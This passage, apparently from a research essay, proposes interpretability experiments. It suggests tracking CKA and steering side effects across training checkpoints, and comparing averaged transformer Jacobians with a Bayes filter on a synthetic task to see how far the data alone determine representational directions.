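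Researchers should save checkpoints from the first step onward and measure both CKA and the side effects of steering. Two-hop swaps, with a swap of the final answer as a control, would show whether each model also uses the directions to reason.

A smaller version is possible with artificial data, where the experimenter decides how the tokens relate. For their artificial task, Ostrow and colleagues computed the averaged Jacobians of the trained transformers and of a Bayes filter, the ideal calculation for predicting the next token. The filter has no layers, attention or skip connections, so its Jacobian depends only on the data. Training several architectures on the same task and comparing each with the filter would show how far the data alone determine the directions, though a task with three hidden quantities is much simpler than modeling text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.
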